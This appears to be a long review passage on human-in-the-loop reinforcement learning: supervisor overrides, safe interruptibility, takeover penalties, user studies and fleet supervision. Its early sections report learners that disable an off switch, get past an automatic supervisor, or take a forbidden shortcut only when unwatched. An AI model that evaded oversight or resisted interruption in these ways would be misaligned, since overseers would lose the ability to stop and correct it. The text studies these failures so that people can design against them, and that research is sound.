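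If the supervisor will leave after training, the direct route is the right one to learn. If the supervisor stays, a Q-learning student still takes the direct route and earns 5 on average when it could earn 8. A designer may accept that loss, because the student could earn the extra 3 only by avoiding the supervisor.

Adapting to being overruled makes more sense if the overruling comes from an automatic safety filter that will stay on permanently. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) describes robots that train and operate with the same filter, which replaces only actions that fail a safety check. The policy learns strategies that rarely trigger the filter.

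The result also depends on which action the system records. If it records "go on" even when the supervisor stops the robot, the value of going on at the doorway falls to 5, and Q-learning takes the detour as well.

### What the algorithms did in experiments

Langlois and Everitt tested four algorithms on a small task with a flawed reward. The student first chooses between a simulated job and a real one, and gets the other 10% of the time. In either job, it can complete the work honestly or exploit the flaw. Honest work earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw earns 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. Before a real job, the supervisor runs the student's policy in simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real job, with a penalty of 3.

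The expected rewards in the table follow from these rules.

| Policy | Job it chooses | What happens in a real job | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work throughout | Real | The student completes it | 1.8 |
| Learned by Q-learning or Virtual Sarsa | Real | The supervisor aborts it | −2.6 |
| Learned by Empirical Sarsa | Simulated | The supervisor aborts it | 0.6 |

For each algorithm, all 100 training runs led to the same policy. Q-learning values the real job at 2.8 and keeps choosing it, although the supervisor nearly always aborts it. Empirical Sarsa takes the abort into account when it chooses a job, so it prefers the simulation, where nobody intervenes. If it ends up in the real job anyway, it still tries to exploit the flaw, because its update ignores changes to the current action. Evolution strategies found a way past the supervisor and scored highest. In *Trial without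 Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) also saw a student get past an automatic supervisor. Langlois and Everitt suggest that the low-scoring students may be the best to have, because their behaviour makes the flaw in the reward obvious.

They also used two grid worlds from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017). In one, the student has to pass a cell where it has a 50% chance of being stopped for the rest of the attempt. It can avoid this by first taking a longer path to a button that disables the off switch. In the other, the student can drink whisky on its way to some gold. The whisky earns a small reward but makes most later actions random.

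| Algorithm | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No |

No algorithm did the right thing in both cases. Each one either accounts for changes to its actions or ignores them, and none distinguishes changes made by a supervisor from those caused by self-inflicted damage. The off-switch result for Virtual Sarsa is less certain than the others because individual runs switched between strategies during training.

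The designer can tell a supervisor's intervention from the whisky's effect and record them differently. If the data contains the executed action when a supervisor steps in, Q-learning ignores the supervisor. When the whisky changes the action, the designer can record the action the student chose instead, so that Q-learning treats the damage as part of the environment and learns to avoid the whisky. This works only if the change depends on what the student would do in the current state, so it wouldn't work for a supervisor who checks the student's behaviour elsewhere, as in the simulated job.

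### Why on-policy versus off-policy is the wrong test

Leike and colleagues had already found that Q-learning agents drank the whisky and Sarsa agents avoided it. They attributed the difference to Q-learning being off-policy and Sarsa being on-policy, which means that Sarsa learns the value of the policy it is following. If so, a designer who wanted a student to ignore interruptions would only need to pick an off-policy algorithm.

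Virtual Sarsa is on-policy, since its next action comes from the student's current policy, yet it ends up ignoring the supervisor just as Q-learning does. Whether an algorithm ignores the supervisor therefore depends less on whether it is on-policy than on whether the supervisor's changes can enter the value that its update passes back.

Overrides can also affect what the student learns in less obvious ways than through Sarsa's next action. Many systems speed up learning by adding up the rewards from several recorded steps before they use a Q-value. Leike and colleagues turned this off in Rainbow, a descendant of Q-learning, because with three-step returns it quickly learned to avoid the whisky. In the route example, a return that runs from the start of the direct route to its end includes the supervisor's stop, so it averages 5 whichever algorithm uses it.

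### Safe interruptibility and its limits

Orseau and Armstrong proved a narrower result five years earlier. They call a student safely interruptible if interruptions during training don't stop it from eventually learning to act as though nobody will interrupt it again. It should neither avoid interruptions nor seek them. They treat an interruption as a temporary change of policy, in which the student follows a fixed routine such as stepping back from a cliff. Langlois and Everitt's model also allows changes that depend on the student's policy.

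Q-learning is safely interruptible under their assumptions, but ordinary Sarsa is not. Their counterexample uses a discount factor of 0.5 and gives the student two options. The first earns 0.9 at every step, for a discounted total of 1.8. The second earns 1 at every step, for a total of 2, but only if nobody interrupts. If interruptions succeed at least half the time, the second option's total is at most 1.75, so Sarsa learns to choose the first. Their remedy, Safe Sarsa, draws the next action in the update from the student's own policy, which is the same idea as Virtual Sarsa.

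Orseau and Armstrong's proof requires that interruptions sometimes fail, with a probability that shrinks over time, because a student that the supervisor always stops at the doorway never finds out that going on is worth 10. In one of their schedules, the chance that pressing the button works after t steps is 1 − c/log(t), where c is a constant of at most 1. With c = 1, about 7% of presses would still do nothing after a million steps. A smaller constant makes the button more reliable but gives the student fewer chances to explore, and neither option suits a robot at the edge of a real cliff.

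*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the definition to several agents that people can interrupt separately. Its result for Q-learning is also conditional on exploration.

The convergence proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa require the student to try every action in every state infinitely often, which the usual ε-greedy exploration doesn't guarantee when a supervisor can block actions. The proofs also cover only tables of Q-values in the long run, not the first hour of training or a neural network that has to estimate values for states it has never seen. Empirical Sarsa may not even have a stable solution to converge to.

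There is also no general result for methods that adjust a policy directly. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether all of them can be made safely interruptible. In a small extra test, Langlois and Everitt found that REINFORCE, a standard policy-gradient method, behaved differently from their four other algorithms, and they left the explanation for later work.

HIL-SERL stores the action that was executed, but its update uses the next action chosen by its current policy. This makes it similar to Virtual Sarsa, so in principle it should tend to ignore takeovers, but no one has proved this for HIL-SERL.

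Discarding interrupted attempts can also mislead the student. *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias* gives an example in which a student chooses between two actions. Ignoring the discount factor, action b is worth 1/2 and action a is worth 1/3, because a sometimes leads to an outcome worth 2/3 and sometimes to a worse one. If a supervisor interrupts whenever the worse outcome is coming, and the designer deletes those attempts, only the good outcomes of a remain. The student then values a at 2/3 and prefers it to b, so it is also interrupted more often.

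### Relying on a teacher who will leave

A teacher's override can also make a bad action look good. Suppose the student, a robot, chooses to drive straight on at the top of a staircase, but the teacher turns it left and it then earns a reward of 10. If the system records "left", the student learns that turning left is worth 10 and learns nothing about driving straight on. If the system records "straight on", the student learns that driving towards the stairs is worth 10, and it will fall once the teacher has gone. A system that trains with a temporary teacher should therefore record the executed action.

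Even with correct records, the student can learn to rely on the human. *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (2022) describes a simulated car that learned from human takeovers. The method normally discourages the student from causing takeovers. Without this part, the car drove straight towards the edge of the road. It had learned to make the human take over all the time because that raised its estimated values, and it kept leaving the road in tests without the human.

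A teacher who judges behaviour instead of taking over may cause less of this. In *Parenting* (2019), a student in a version of the off-switch grid world learned from a person's choices between clips of behaviour. After 50 queries, it never pressed the button that disables interruption in 100 trials, because a person would never prefer a clip of it doing so. In a related grid world, its policy stayed optimal in 96 of 100 trials after the researchers removed the supervisor, and it ran into a wall in the other four. Both worlds were tiny, and little changed in them when the supervisor left.

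The problem is harder if the student can see whether anyone is watching. In another of Leike and colleagues' grid worlds, a supervisor is present in half of the attempts and deducts 30 from the reward if the student takes a forbidden shortcut. The student can see whether the supervisor is there, so it learns from the reward to take the shortcut when it is alone. Neither Q-learning nor Sarsa fixes this, because the supervisor changes the reward and not the action. Leike and colleagues suggest random inspections, which would give the student a constant reason to behave as if someone were watching.

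### What a takeover penalty teaches

The usual way to discourage the student from relying on the human is to penalise takeovers. This also speeds up learning, since a takeover often follows a mistake. RLIF learns from such penalties alone. But penalising takeovers means the student gains as much by avoiding correction as by avoiding mistakes.

In the route example, suppose the system subtracts a penalty c from the reward for the step just before the supervisor stops the robot. This happens on half of the direct trips, so the direct route's value under Q-learning becomes 10 − c/2. With c = 6, that value is 7, and the student takes the detour, as it does for any c above 4, although going direct was never a mistake. Q-learning's values are unaffected when the supervisor changes an action, but the penalty lowers them because it is part of the reward.

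The harm from penalizing takeovers depends on why the teacher steps in. If takeovers nearly always follow bad driving, the student avoids them mostly by driving better. If the teacher stops the robot for other reasons, such as rain or someone needing the corridor, the student learns from the penalty where people tend to interrupt it. The teacher could mark such stops so that they carry no penalty.

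The size of the penalty matters too. In the driving study, a fixed penalty for every takeover left the student unable to learn to drive correctly. The method worked better when the penalty depended on how much the direction of the student's action differed from the human's, so that a student whose action was nearly right received only a small penalty. *HAIM-DRL* (2024) uses a similar mild penalty and applies it only to the first step of a takeover, on the grounds that this is when the student departed from what the human wanted. Neither refinement would help at the doorway, because stopping is so different from going on.

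### Credit for a rescued mistake

A successful rescue can distort learning in the opposite direction. Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 for plugging in a connector, with a discount factor of 0.98. It grasps the plug badly, the operator takes over 15 steps later, and the plug is in after another 15. The recorded return for the bad grasp is 0.98³⁰, or about 0.55, although the attempt would have failed and earned 0 without the operator. A good grasp that leads to success in 20 steps has a return of about 0.67, so it still ranks higher once the robot has tried it, but until then the bad grasp may be the best one the robot knows.

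An update that uses the student's own next action should limit this false credit, because it passes back the value of what the student would do after the bad grasp. But neural networks tend to give similar actions similar values, so some of the value of the human's correction can spread to the student's action and then to the steps before it.

A student that learns from whole recorded returns gets the full 0.55. Wang and Wang (2026), in *Max-Q Selective Imitation for Human-in-the-Loop Online Robot Learning*, chose such returns because they credit the human's corrections directly. At each state, their student compares its own action with a stored one and imitates the one with the higher value. On a real USB task, it reached 99% success in 30 minutes, while HIL-SERL needed about five hours. False credit therefore doesn't always prevent fast learning, though Wang and Wang did not test the effect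 of the recorded returns separately.

The simplest remedy is to give the human's steps no credit for the final outcome. When a human takes over during an attempt, the method in *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs* (2026) uses the outcome to judge only the steps the student takes after the human hands back control. The student learns to imitate the human's steps instead. A good correction therefore isn't penalized if the student fails later, but the student learns nothing from the outcome about the steps that made the takeover necessary.

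Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, instead lower the value of those steps. Their system, PACT, adds the following to HIL-SERL:

1. Before training, a network learns from 20 demonstrations to estimate how far along a task is, from 0 to 1.
2. After a successful attempt with a takeover, PACT looks for a point before the takeover where estimated progress fell by more than 0.045 within four steps. The suspect stretch runs from there until progress recovers or the human steps in.
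3. At the takeover, PACT compares the Q-values of the student's action and the human's. If the student's is higher, the difference is the correction. If not, the correction is zero.
4. PACT subtracts the correction from the learning targets in the suspect stretch, with a weight that rises from about 0.05 at the beginning to 1 at the end.
5. It also trains the policy to move towards the human's action and away from the student's.

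Suppose the Q-values at the takeover are 0.7 for the student's action and 0.5 for the human's. The correction is 0.2, so PACT lowers the target by 0.01 at the start of the stretch, 0.04 in the middle and 0.2 at the end. It lowers the target less for the early steps because they may have been harmless exploration.

Liu and colleagues compared PACT with HIL-SERL on five tasks with a real robot arm.

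| Task | Success, HIL-SERL / PACT | Training steps under human control, HIL-SERL / PACT | Training minutes, HIL-SERL / PACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing a toaster handle | 85% / 95% | 43.6% / 19.1% | 23.2 / 21.4 |
| Inserting a block | 73% / 90% | 45.3% / 32.5% | 51.8 / 30.3 |
| Picking out a banana | 67% / 95% | 35.8% / 26.1% | 75.0 / 46.6 |
| Moving an eggplant to a plate | 55% / 70% | 54.9% / 36.6% | 110.8 / 94.5 |
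| Moving a part between pegs | 10% / 62.5% | 56.0% / 47.2% | 142.6 / 122.1 |
| Average | 58.0% / 82.5% | 47.1% / 32.3% | 80.7 / 63.0 |

Correcting the values accounts for much of the gain. On the block task, the success rate after 30 minutes was 90% with the full system, 80% without the policy training in step 5, and 60% without the correction.

Liu and colleagues also compared the learned Q-values in the suspect stretches with the recorded returns. HIL-SERL's values were higher than the returns in all five tasks, by 0.02 to 0.11, and PACT's were lower, by 0.04 to 0.15. PACT's lower values aren't necessarily wrong, because the recorded return includes the human's rescue and a student working alone should get a lower return. But the comparison doesn't show how much lower, so PACT's values may still be too low. PACT may also pick out the wrong steps in tasks where progress doesn't rise steadily,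 such as those with repeated movements.

PACT's correction depends on Q-values that are still being learned, so it can leave the human's actions undervalued. ReF-HIL has a separate standard, the floor it sets under the values of good actions. The floor applies to a reference action supplied by a policy trained on successful human experience. When ReF-HIL lowers the values of the student's actions before a takeover, it pushes them below the reference action's value by a margin equal to the value lost in one step. If the reference action is worth 0.60, the student's action 0.65 and the margin 0.05, the student's value has to fall to 0.55. The reference value stays fixed, so only a change in the student's value can satisfy the correction.

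The operator can also mark a state as beyond recovery. ReF-HIL then sets that state's value to what the student would get by receiving the step penalty until time ran out, so the values of successful states don't raise it. Marking states takes extra work and judgement from the operator.

Luo, Wang and colleagues tested each final policy in 60 attempts per task. In the hardest task, routing two branches of a cable, ReF-HIL succeeded 95% of the time and HIL-SERL never did. Without the changes to value learning, ReF-HIL's success rate fell to 46.7%. That test removed the floor along with the corrections, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from preventing false credit. Much of it may have come from the floor. After five minutes of training, the version without these changes greatly undervalued the early steps of a good cable-routing attempt, with an average error of 0.65, compared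 with 0.14 for the full system. A student can therefore undervalue the early steps of a good attempt as well as overvalue mistakes that a human rescued it from, and lowering values before takeovers corrects only the overvaluing.

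## Testing the arrangement with real teachers

Many of the experiments on who should start an interaction used programs as teachers. Cai and colleagues did so because experiments with people take a long time and the results vary a lot between trials. But a system that people will teach has to cope with that variation. An arrangement that works best with a program may do worse with a person, who can misunderstand a question, ignore it or get bored.

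### One robot, four ways of asking

Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz (2010), in *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners*, had 24 people teach a humanoid robot called Simon concepts such as "house", using 24 paper pieces that differed in colour, shape and size. The teacher placed one piece above another, with 552 possible pairs, and told Simon whether the pair was an example of the concept. A house was any pair with a pink triangle above a square. The teacher could also test Simon by asking it whether a pair was an example.

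A pair has six features. After one example of a house, each feature could be essential or irrelevant, which leaves 2⁶ = 64 possible rules. Simon looked for a pair that would be a house under half of the remaining rules, so that either answer would eliminate half of them. Six such answers are enough to find the rule, which makes seven examples in all. A perfect teacher needs only five, according to a formula in *Guided Teaching Interactions with Robots* (Cakmak, 2012). For instance, the teacher could show two houses that differ in every irrelevant feature, then three pairs that each lack one essential feature.

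Each person taught Simon in four modes:

- No questions: Simon learned only from the examples the teacher chose.
- A question every turn: Simon asked for a particular pair after every label.
- Conditional questions: Simon asked only if the teacher's last label had taught it nothing, or if more than 80% of the possible pairs would teach it nothing.
- Invited questions: Simon asked only when the teacher said, "Do you have any questions?"

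Cakmak's thesis reports the same experiment but gives a stricter rule for conditional questions. Simon asks a question only after two useless labels in a row, or when fewer than about 2% of pairs would teach it anything.

In each request, Simon asked the teacher to swap one piece, for example to replace the bottom piece with a large pink circle. Some useful pairs were two swaps away, so Simon learned nothing from the pair in between. The teachers knew they could ignore any request.

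| | No questions | Every turn | Conditional | Invited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy (F1 score) | 77.8% | 100% | 98.6% | 97.5% |
| People who taught the exact rule | 6 | 24 | 23 | 20 |
| Average examples needed to do so | 10.7 | 8.3 | 8.4 | 9.3 |
| Control (1 = all the teacher's, 7 = all Simon's) | 2.50 | 4.46 | 3.25 | 3.25 |
| Enjoyment (1 to 7) | 4.92 | 5.46 | 5.46 | 6.04 |
| Average number of questions | 0 | 6.5 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
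| Share of questions answered | | 79% | 69% | 66% |

The F1 score combines the share of pairs Simon accepted that were correct with the share of correct pairs that it accepted. Simon learned significantly better in the three modes with questions than in the mode without them, and those three did not differ significantly from each other. The row for examples needed includes only people who succeeded, so for the mode without questions it describes the best six teachers.

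Without questions, people stopped teaching too early. They estimated Simon's accuracy at 88% on average, ten points too high. With questions, they underestimated it by four to six points and often kept teaching after Simon had learned the rule.

When people had to choose between conditional and invited questions, two-thirds chose invited questions because they wanted more control. The others said conditional questions took less effort and felt more balanced. Many found it easiest when the robot asked a question every turn, but several felt that their own part hardly mattered, and one said it "turned my brain off". Cakmak and colleagues suggest invited questions for expert teachers, who can do much of the work themselves, and more direction from the robot for novices, who tend to choose uninformative examples.

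The researchers had expected people to answer a larger share of the questions when Simon asked fewer, but people answered a smaller share. The reason seems to be the quality of the questions. About 26% of conditional questions concerned pairs that would teach Simon nothing, compared with 7% of the questions it asked every turn. By the time Simon asked a conditional question, few useful pairs remained, and the pair on the table was rarely one swap away from any of them. Among the useful questions alone, people answered a slightly larger share of the conditional ones (about 87%) than of those asked every turn (84%).

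The design has two weaknesses. Everyone started with the mode in which Simon asked no questions, so they had more practice by the time they used the other modes. People also taught a different concept in each mode, and found some more intuitive than others. Practice is unlikely to explain why four times as many people taught the exact rule when Simon asked every turn, but it could explain some of the smaller differences in ratings.

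### From sorting shapes to reinforcement learning

Simon was learning to classify pairs. It received no reward, and a wrong guess did no damage, so the accuracy figures and the number of examples don't apply to reinforcement learning.

Teachers' behaviour probably affects which arrangement works better, because people supervising a robot can lose track of what it knows, ignore questions that seem pointless and want a say in when it interrupts. The study by Jiang and colleagues offers some support, since people supervising a walking robot found the work easier when it could also call them. But that robot didn't learn from the help, so the study can't show which arrangement teaches a student more.

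Cakmak points out that a person can't sensibly specify the tiny movement a robot arm should make in a single state, because such movements only make sense as part of a longer motion. Instead of asking for one, the robot could perform a whole movement and ask whether it was right, move to a starting position and ask for a demonstration, or ask whether a feature such as the angle of its hand matters.

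### What a simulated teacher leaves out

A simulated teacher usually answers every question, whereas Simon's teachers left 21% to 34% unanswered. A student that pauses until someone replies could lose a lot of training time.

Unlike programs, real teachers can also misread the student. In a pilot study in *Transparent Active Learning for Robots*, Chao, Cakmak and Thomaz had Simon ask its questions without speaking. It pointed at the piece it wanted to replace, looked towards the group containing the new piece and lit up its ears in the right colour. The researchers expected this to be clear, but Cakmak reports that most participants didn't understand it. One woman learned only afterwards that Simon had been asking her questions, and felt bad that she hadn't answered any.

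Real teachers are also slow and inconsistent, as the GAINS study found when operators marked the same videos repeatedly. In *Teacher-Aware Active Robot Learning*, Racca, Oulasvirta and Kyrki (2019) argue that when the student chooses questions only for the information they provide, it can slow the teacher down or cause more errors. Tests with a simulated teacher can't reveal this problem, because all questions are equally easy for a program. The researchers designed a strategy that also considers how one question follows from another, and tested it with 26 people and a small humanoid robot.

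*Understanding the Relationship between Interactions and Outcomes in Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning* (2021) describes two ways the form of an interaction affects the training data. The form determines what the teacher can express and affects how well the teacher does the job. For example, a person who has to choose between two equally bad grasps can't tell the robot what a good grasp would be. A comparison of interaction forms that assumes perfect answers measures only the first effect.

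A designer can make a simulated teacher more realistic by adding delays, errors and refusals, but the right rates can only come from studying real people. Those rates also depend on the arrangement. A simulated teacher that refused a quarter of all questions at random would not behave like Simon's teachers, who mostly answered useful questions and mostly ignored useless ones.

Simulated teachers can understate how well a method works as well as overstate it. In the Pac-Man experiment by Yu and colleagues, people trained better students than a program with an optimal policy did. Taylor and colleagues expect that a method tuned on programs will need changes for people, and vice versa. Simulation is still an easy way to find faults and discard weak designs before asking people to spend hours on them.

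### Showing the teacher what the student has learned

A teacher who decides when to step in often has to guess from the student's movements what it is trying to do. In *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction*, Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues tested whether a display helps. Twelve people taught a robot arm to assemble a chair by moving the arm whenever they saw a mistake. The robot learned from these corrections with HG-DAgger.

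Each person taught the robot in three conditions, and the order varied between people:

- In one, they saw only the robot's movements.
- In another, a screen also showed the points the robot planned to reach, in green if it was confident and red if several copies of its policy disagreed.
- In the third, an augmented-reality headset showed the points in the workspace itself, and a wristband squeezed the person's wrist when the robot approached a point it was unsure about.

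When people saw only the robot's movements, 35% of the time they misjudged which chair leg it was trying to fit and taught it about the wrong one. This never happened with either display. The robot also placed the parts more accurately with the screen than with movements alone, and most accurately with the headset. People preferred both displays to movements alone, although several found the headset heavy and uncomfortable.

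The wristband works much like a call for attention, although the teacher still decides whether to act. This matters when comparing who starts the interaction. If a student's request for help also reveals what it is unsure about, while the teacher in the other condition sees only the student's movements, any difference in results may come from that extra information rather than from who starts, so both conditions should have the same display.

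Asking less often can also leave the teacher less informed. Habibian and colleagues note that methods designed to reduce human involvement give the teacher fewer chances to see what the robot has learned. A display can make up for this, but a detailed one takes effort to read. Baraka, Idrees and colleagues, in *Human-Interactive Robot Learning* (2025), define the field to include two-way communication, so the robot must also influence what the human teaches it.

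### How the cost measure can reverse a ranking

Teachers took the fewest steps when Simon asked no questions, averaging 19.8, compared with 20.4 when it asked every turn. But the sessions without questions were the longest, at 6.8 minutes compared with 5.5 when Simon asked every turn. Each step took about 21 seconds when teachers had to think of every example and 16 seconds when Simon kept suggesting them. These differences were not statistically significant, but they show that the mode with the fewest steps need not be the quickest.

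The choice of measure matters more in the driving experiment by Cai and colleagues. The table compares AIM, whose student asks for help, with the two teacher-initiated methods.

| | HG-DAgger | PVP | AIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps counted as involving the teacher | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,900 |
| Steps the teacher controlled | 900 | 400 | 1,900 |
| All training steps | 2,000 | 2,000 | 7,700 |
| Success without the teacher | 61% | 62% | 82% |

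AIM takes the least human effort by the measure in the first row, but the most if effort is measured by the amount of driving or the length of the session. Suppose watching one step takes 1 unit of effort and driving one step takes k units. PVP then takes 1,600 + 400k units, and AIM takes 1,900k. The two are equal when k is about 1.07, so AIM takes less effort only if driving is less than 7% more tiring than watching. If driving is twice as tiring, AIM takes 3,800 units and PVP takes 2,400.

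AIM's student was also much better, so the extra effort may be worthwhile. But a fair comparison would then give PVP's student over 50% more teaching. The calculation also leaves out the time the teacher spends on call, which is nearly four times as long with AIM.

### Running the test

Suppose a designer wants to know whether a student should ask for help or the teacher should decide when to give it. A test with people could work as follows:

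1. Change only who starts. Use the same student, form of help and display in every condition.
2. Fix the human's time, for example at 20 minutes per condition, and let the number of labels vary. In the car-price study by Suh and colleagues, people gave labels about six times as fast when the student asked the questions, so with an equal number of labels that condition would get only about a sixth of the human time.
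3. Include a student that asks at random, about as often as the one being tested. If it does equally well, the trigger isn't choosing useful moments.
4. Vary the order of conditions, and match conditions with different tasks for different people. Four conditions have 24 possible orders, so 24 people could each have a different one. The student should start from the same policy every time.
5. Give people other work if they would have some in practice. Otherwise, a student that lets them look away saves them nothing.
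6. Record how long people watch, help and wait, how quickly they respond, which requests they ignore and how long the whole session lasts. After each condition, measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire that covers mental and physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well people think they did.
7. Test the student without the teacher, from the same starting positions in every condition.

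Experimenters should decide before the test begins whether the time a teacher spends waiting for requests counts toward the 20 minutes. If the teacher can do useful work between requests, the 20 minutes could cover only watching and helping, with the length of the session reported separately. If the teacher is an expert who has to stay in the room, the 20 minutes should cover the whole session.

Workload also changes as the student improves, so the user study in *BlenDAgger* had people correct both an early policy and an improved one. Everyone received the same improved policy, trained on an expert's data, which made their workloads easier to compare. But this design can't measure how much the student learns from each person's help, so a test of who should start the interaction also needs sessions in which the student learns from the participant.

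Questionnaires written for a single experiment need checking too. In the same study, the questions about whether the robot helped people give corrections had a Cronbach's alpha of only 0.48. This statistic measures how well answers to related questions agree, and Habibian and colleagues required more than 0.7.

The number of people matters more than the number of test runs. Fifty runs with a student trained by one person show how good that student is, but not whether the arrangement would suit anyone else. If the difference in workload between two conditions has a standard deviation of 20 points across people, the average difference has a margin of error of about 11 points with 16 people and about 5 points with 64.

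Bringing 64 people into a robotics laboratory is hard, so Taylor and colleagues built HIPPO Gym, free software for running such experiments over the internet. Participants open a web page and interact with a student in a standard simulated task, such as an Atari game. They can give demonstrations or feedback, click to mark mistakes and change the speed. A server connects the page to the student and controls which buttons and information appear. Researchers can therefore often set up an experiment by changing only the server's code. For example, they could add a button that appears when the student asks for help.

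An online test can't reproduce standing next to a moving robot, but it can rule out poor arrangements before a smaller study with the real robot. Large studies are also possible in person. Tarakli (2025) had primary school pupils teach robots through evaluative feedback in their classroom, with many one-to-one sessions running at once.

The choice of participants can also affect which method does best. Taylor and colleagues cite a study in which non-roboticists taught a robot differently from roboticists, which changed how well some algorithms performed. They recommend recruiting people who vary in age, gender, education and experience with technology and video games. Researchers building a system for warehouse staff need to test it with warehouse staff, even if their own colleagues are easier to recruit.

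## Interaction after deployment

Once a robot carries real parcels or a coding agent edits a company's files, its mistakes can do more harm than mistakes made in training. The people supervising it usually have other work to do, so they can't watch it as closely as people training a system can.

The effect of an intervention depends on whether and how the policy is updated afterwards. If the policy is fixed, a takeover at a junction saves only that delivery, and the robot may make the same wrong turn the next day. If the developer retrains the policy at intervals, the takeover also becomes training data, and the developer can test each new version before any robot uses it. If the policy keeps learning while the robot works, a good correction can help sooner, but a bad one also takes effect sooner, perhaps before anyone has checked the result.

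### Sirius: retraining on takeovers at work

Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, describe Sirius, a system that retrains a robot arm's policy while the arm works. It runs as follows:

1. A person records 30 to 80 demonstrations, and the system trains a first policy on them by behaviour cloning.
2. The robot works with this policy. An operator watches and takes over whenever it goes wrong, so that every task ends in success.
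3. Meanwhile, the system trains the next policy on all the data from earlier rounds.
4. The new policy replaces the old one, and the next round begins.

Most of the data comes from the robot's own routine actions, and some of it shows mistakes. Sirius therefore sorts the steps into four classes and gives each class a weight, which is its intended share of the training divided by its actual share of the data. Takeovers get half of the training, demonstrations keep their actual share, and the 15 robot actions before each takeover get nothing. The robot's other actions make up the rest. Suppose the data has the shares in the second column:

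| Class of step | Share of the data | Share of the training | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 20% | 20% | 1 |
| Takeovers | 10% | 50% | 5 |
| Robot's actions just before a takeover | 5% | 0% | 0 |
| Robot's other actions | 65% | 30% | 0.46 |

The next policy learns to predict the action in each step, and a step with weight 5 counts five times as much as a demonstration step. Sirius stops copying the fifteen actions before a takeover, which last about two seconds, the operator's average reaction time. This window is twice as long as the one in which ReF-HIL lowers values before a takeover. A window that is too long does less harm in Sirius, because the robot loses a few good examples but doesn't learn to avoid harmless behaviour.

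Sirius learns by imitation and needs no reward. Liu and colleagues also used the same data to train an offline reinforcement learning method, which learns from stored data alone, and it did much worse than Sirius. They point out that the operator rescued the bad attempts, so every recorded attempt ended in success, which makes it hard to learn which actions lead to failure.

Sirius was tested over three rounds on two simulated tasks and two real ones (inserting gears and packing coffee pods). Its success rate without human help was 8% higher in simulation and 27% higher on the real robot than that of the best earlier methods. The real-robot figures come from one training run per method and 32 test attempts. The share of steps under human control fell from round to round, and fell further than with an earlier method that gives takeovers extra weight but doesn't discard the actions before them.

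A robot that works for months also produces more data than is practical to keep. In the simulated nut-assembly task, Liu and colleagues limited the memory to 500 of more than 3,000 attempts. Discarding the attempts with the fewest interventions worked at least as well as keeping everything, and training converged twice as fast. Discarding the oldest or newest attempts worked less well.

The operator's hands were free more often in later rounds, but the operator still had to watch all the time. Liu and colleagues list this need for constant watching as a limitation, along with having only one operator per task.

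### A few supervisors for many robots

If robots can call for help, one person can look after several of them. *Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models* (2024) extends Sirius in this direction. A monitor predicts when something will go wrong and calls a person, and the system retrains both the monitor and the policy after each round.

*ARMADA* (2025) also detects failures automatically. Over three rounds, its share of human intervention fell by 23.3 percentage points, compared with 8.8 for Sirius. The drop was larger partly because ARMADA needed more intervention than Sirius in the first round, when it often moved the robot back to an earlier position after a failure.

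A lower intervention rate lets each person supervise more robots, but fewer than the average workload would allow, because requests for help can overlap. If each robot needs help 5% of the time, 20 robots need one person's full attention on average. If requests are independent, two or more of the 20 robots will need help at the same moment 26% of the time, and at least one will have to wait. With ten robots this happens 9% of the time, but the supervisor is idle more than half the time.

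Someone or something then has to decide which robot gets help first. Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-DAgger*, studied this problem for robots that share one policy and learn from the help that any of them receives. They note that Amazon, Waymo and Zoox, among others, already have remote staff who help robots that are stuck or at risk. Their best rule assigns free supervisors in this order:

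1. Robots that can't continue until someone resets them, for example because they have fallen over.
2. Robots that are uncertain, judged in the simulations by disagreement among several copies of the policy.
3. Robots that a learned estimate rates as likely to end up needing a reset.

A supervisor who takes control stays for a minimum number of steps, so that people don't keep switching between robots. At the start of training, the rule gives resets no priority, because a robot with a poor policy will soon fall over again. The fleet learns more from an hour of the supervisor's time if it is spent controlling a few robots.

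Hoque and colleagues measure the result as a return on human effort:

(M / N) × total reward / (1 + human time)

Here M is the number of supervisors, N is the number of robots, the reward is 1 for each completed task, and human time is measured in hundreds of steps. Suppose 10 supervisors help 100 robots for 50,000 steps, and the robots complete 2,000 tasks. The return is 0.1 × 2,000 / 501, or about 0.40. If the robots complete as many tasks with half the help, the return rises to about 0.80.

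In simulations with 100 robots and 10 supervisors, the rule's return was up to 8.8 times that of other ways of assigning help. Its advantage was smaller when the robots had to turn a cube in one hand. The task was too hard for them to learn in the time available, so they usually dropped the cube again after a reset.

The simulated supervisors were programs that always understood the situation and could switch robots instantly. Hoque and colleagues also ran a test with two people and four real robot arms, in which the arms pushed a cube to a target. Their rule again did best, by a small margin. One reason they suggest is that people choose arbitrarily between equally good pushes, which can leave the policy uncertain even when the robot doesn't need help.

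### Coding agents: from approving actions to stepping in

Many people already work with language-model agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how people supervise Claude Code, the company's coding agent. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, such as running a command. Users can turn on automatic approval and can interrupt the agent at any time. The study defines a turn as the agent's work from when it starts until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

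| | Newer users | More experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

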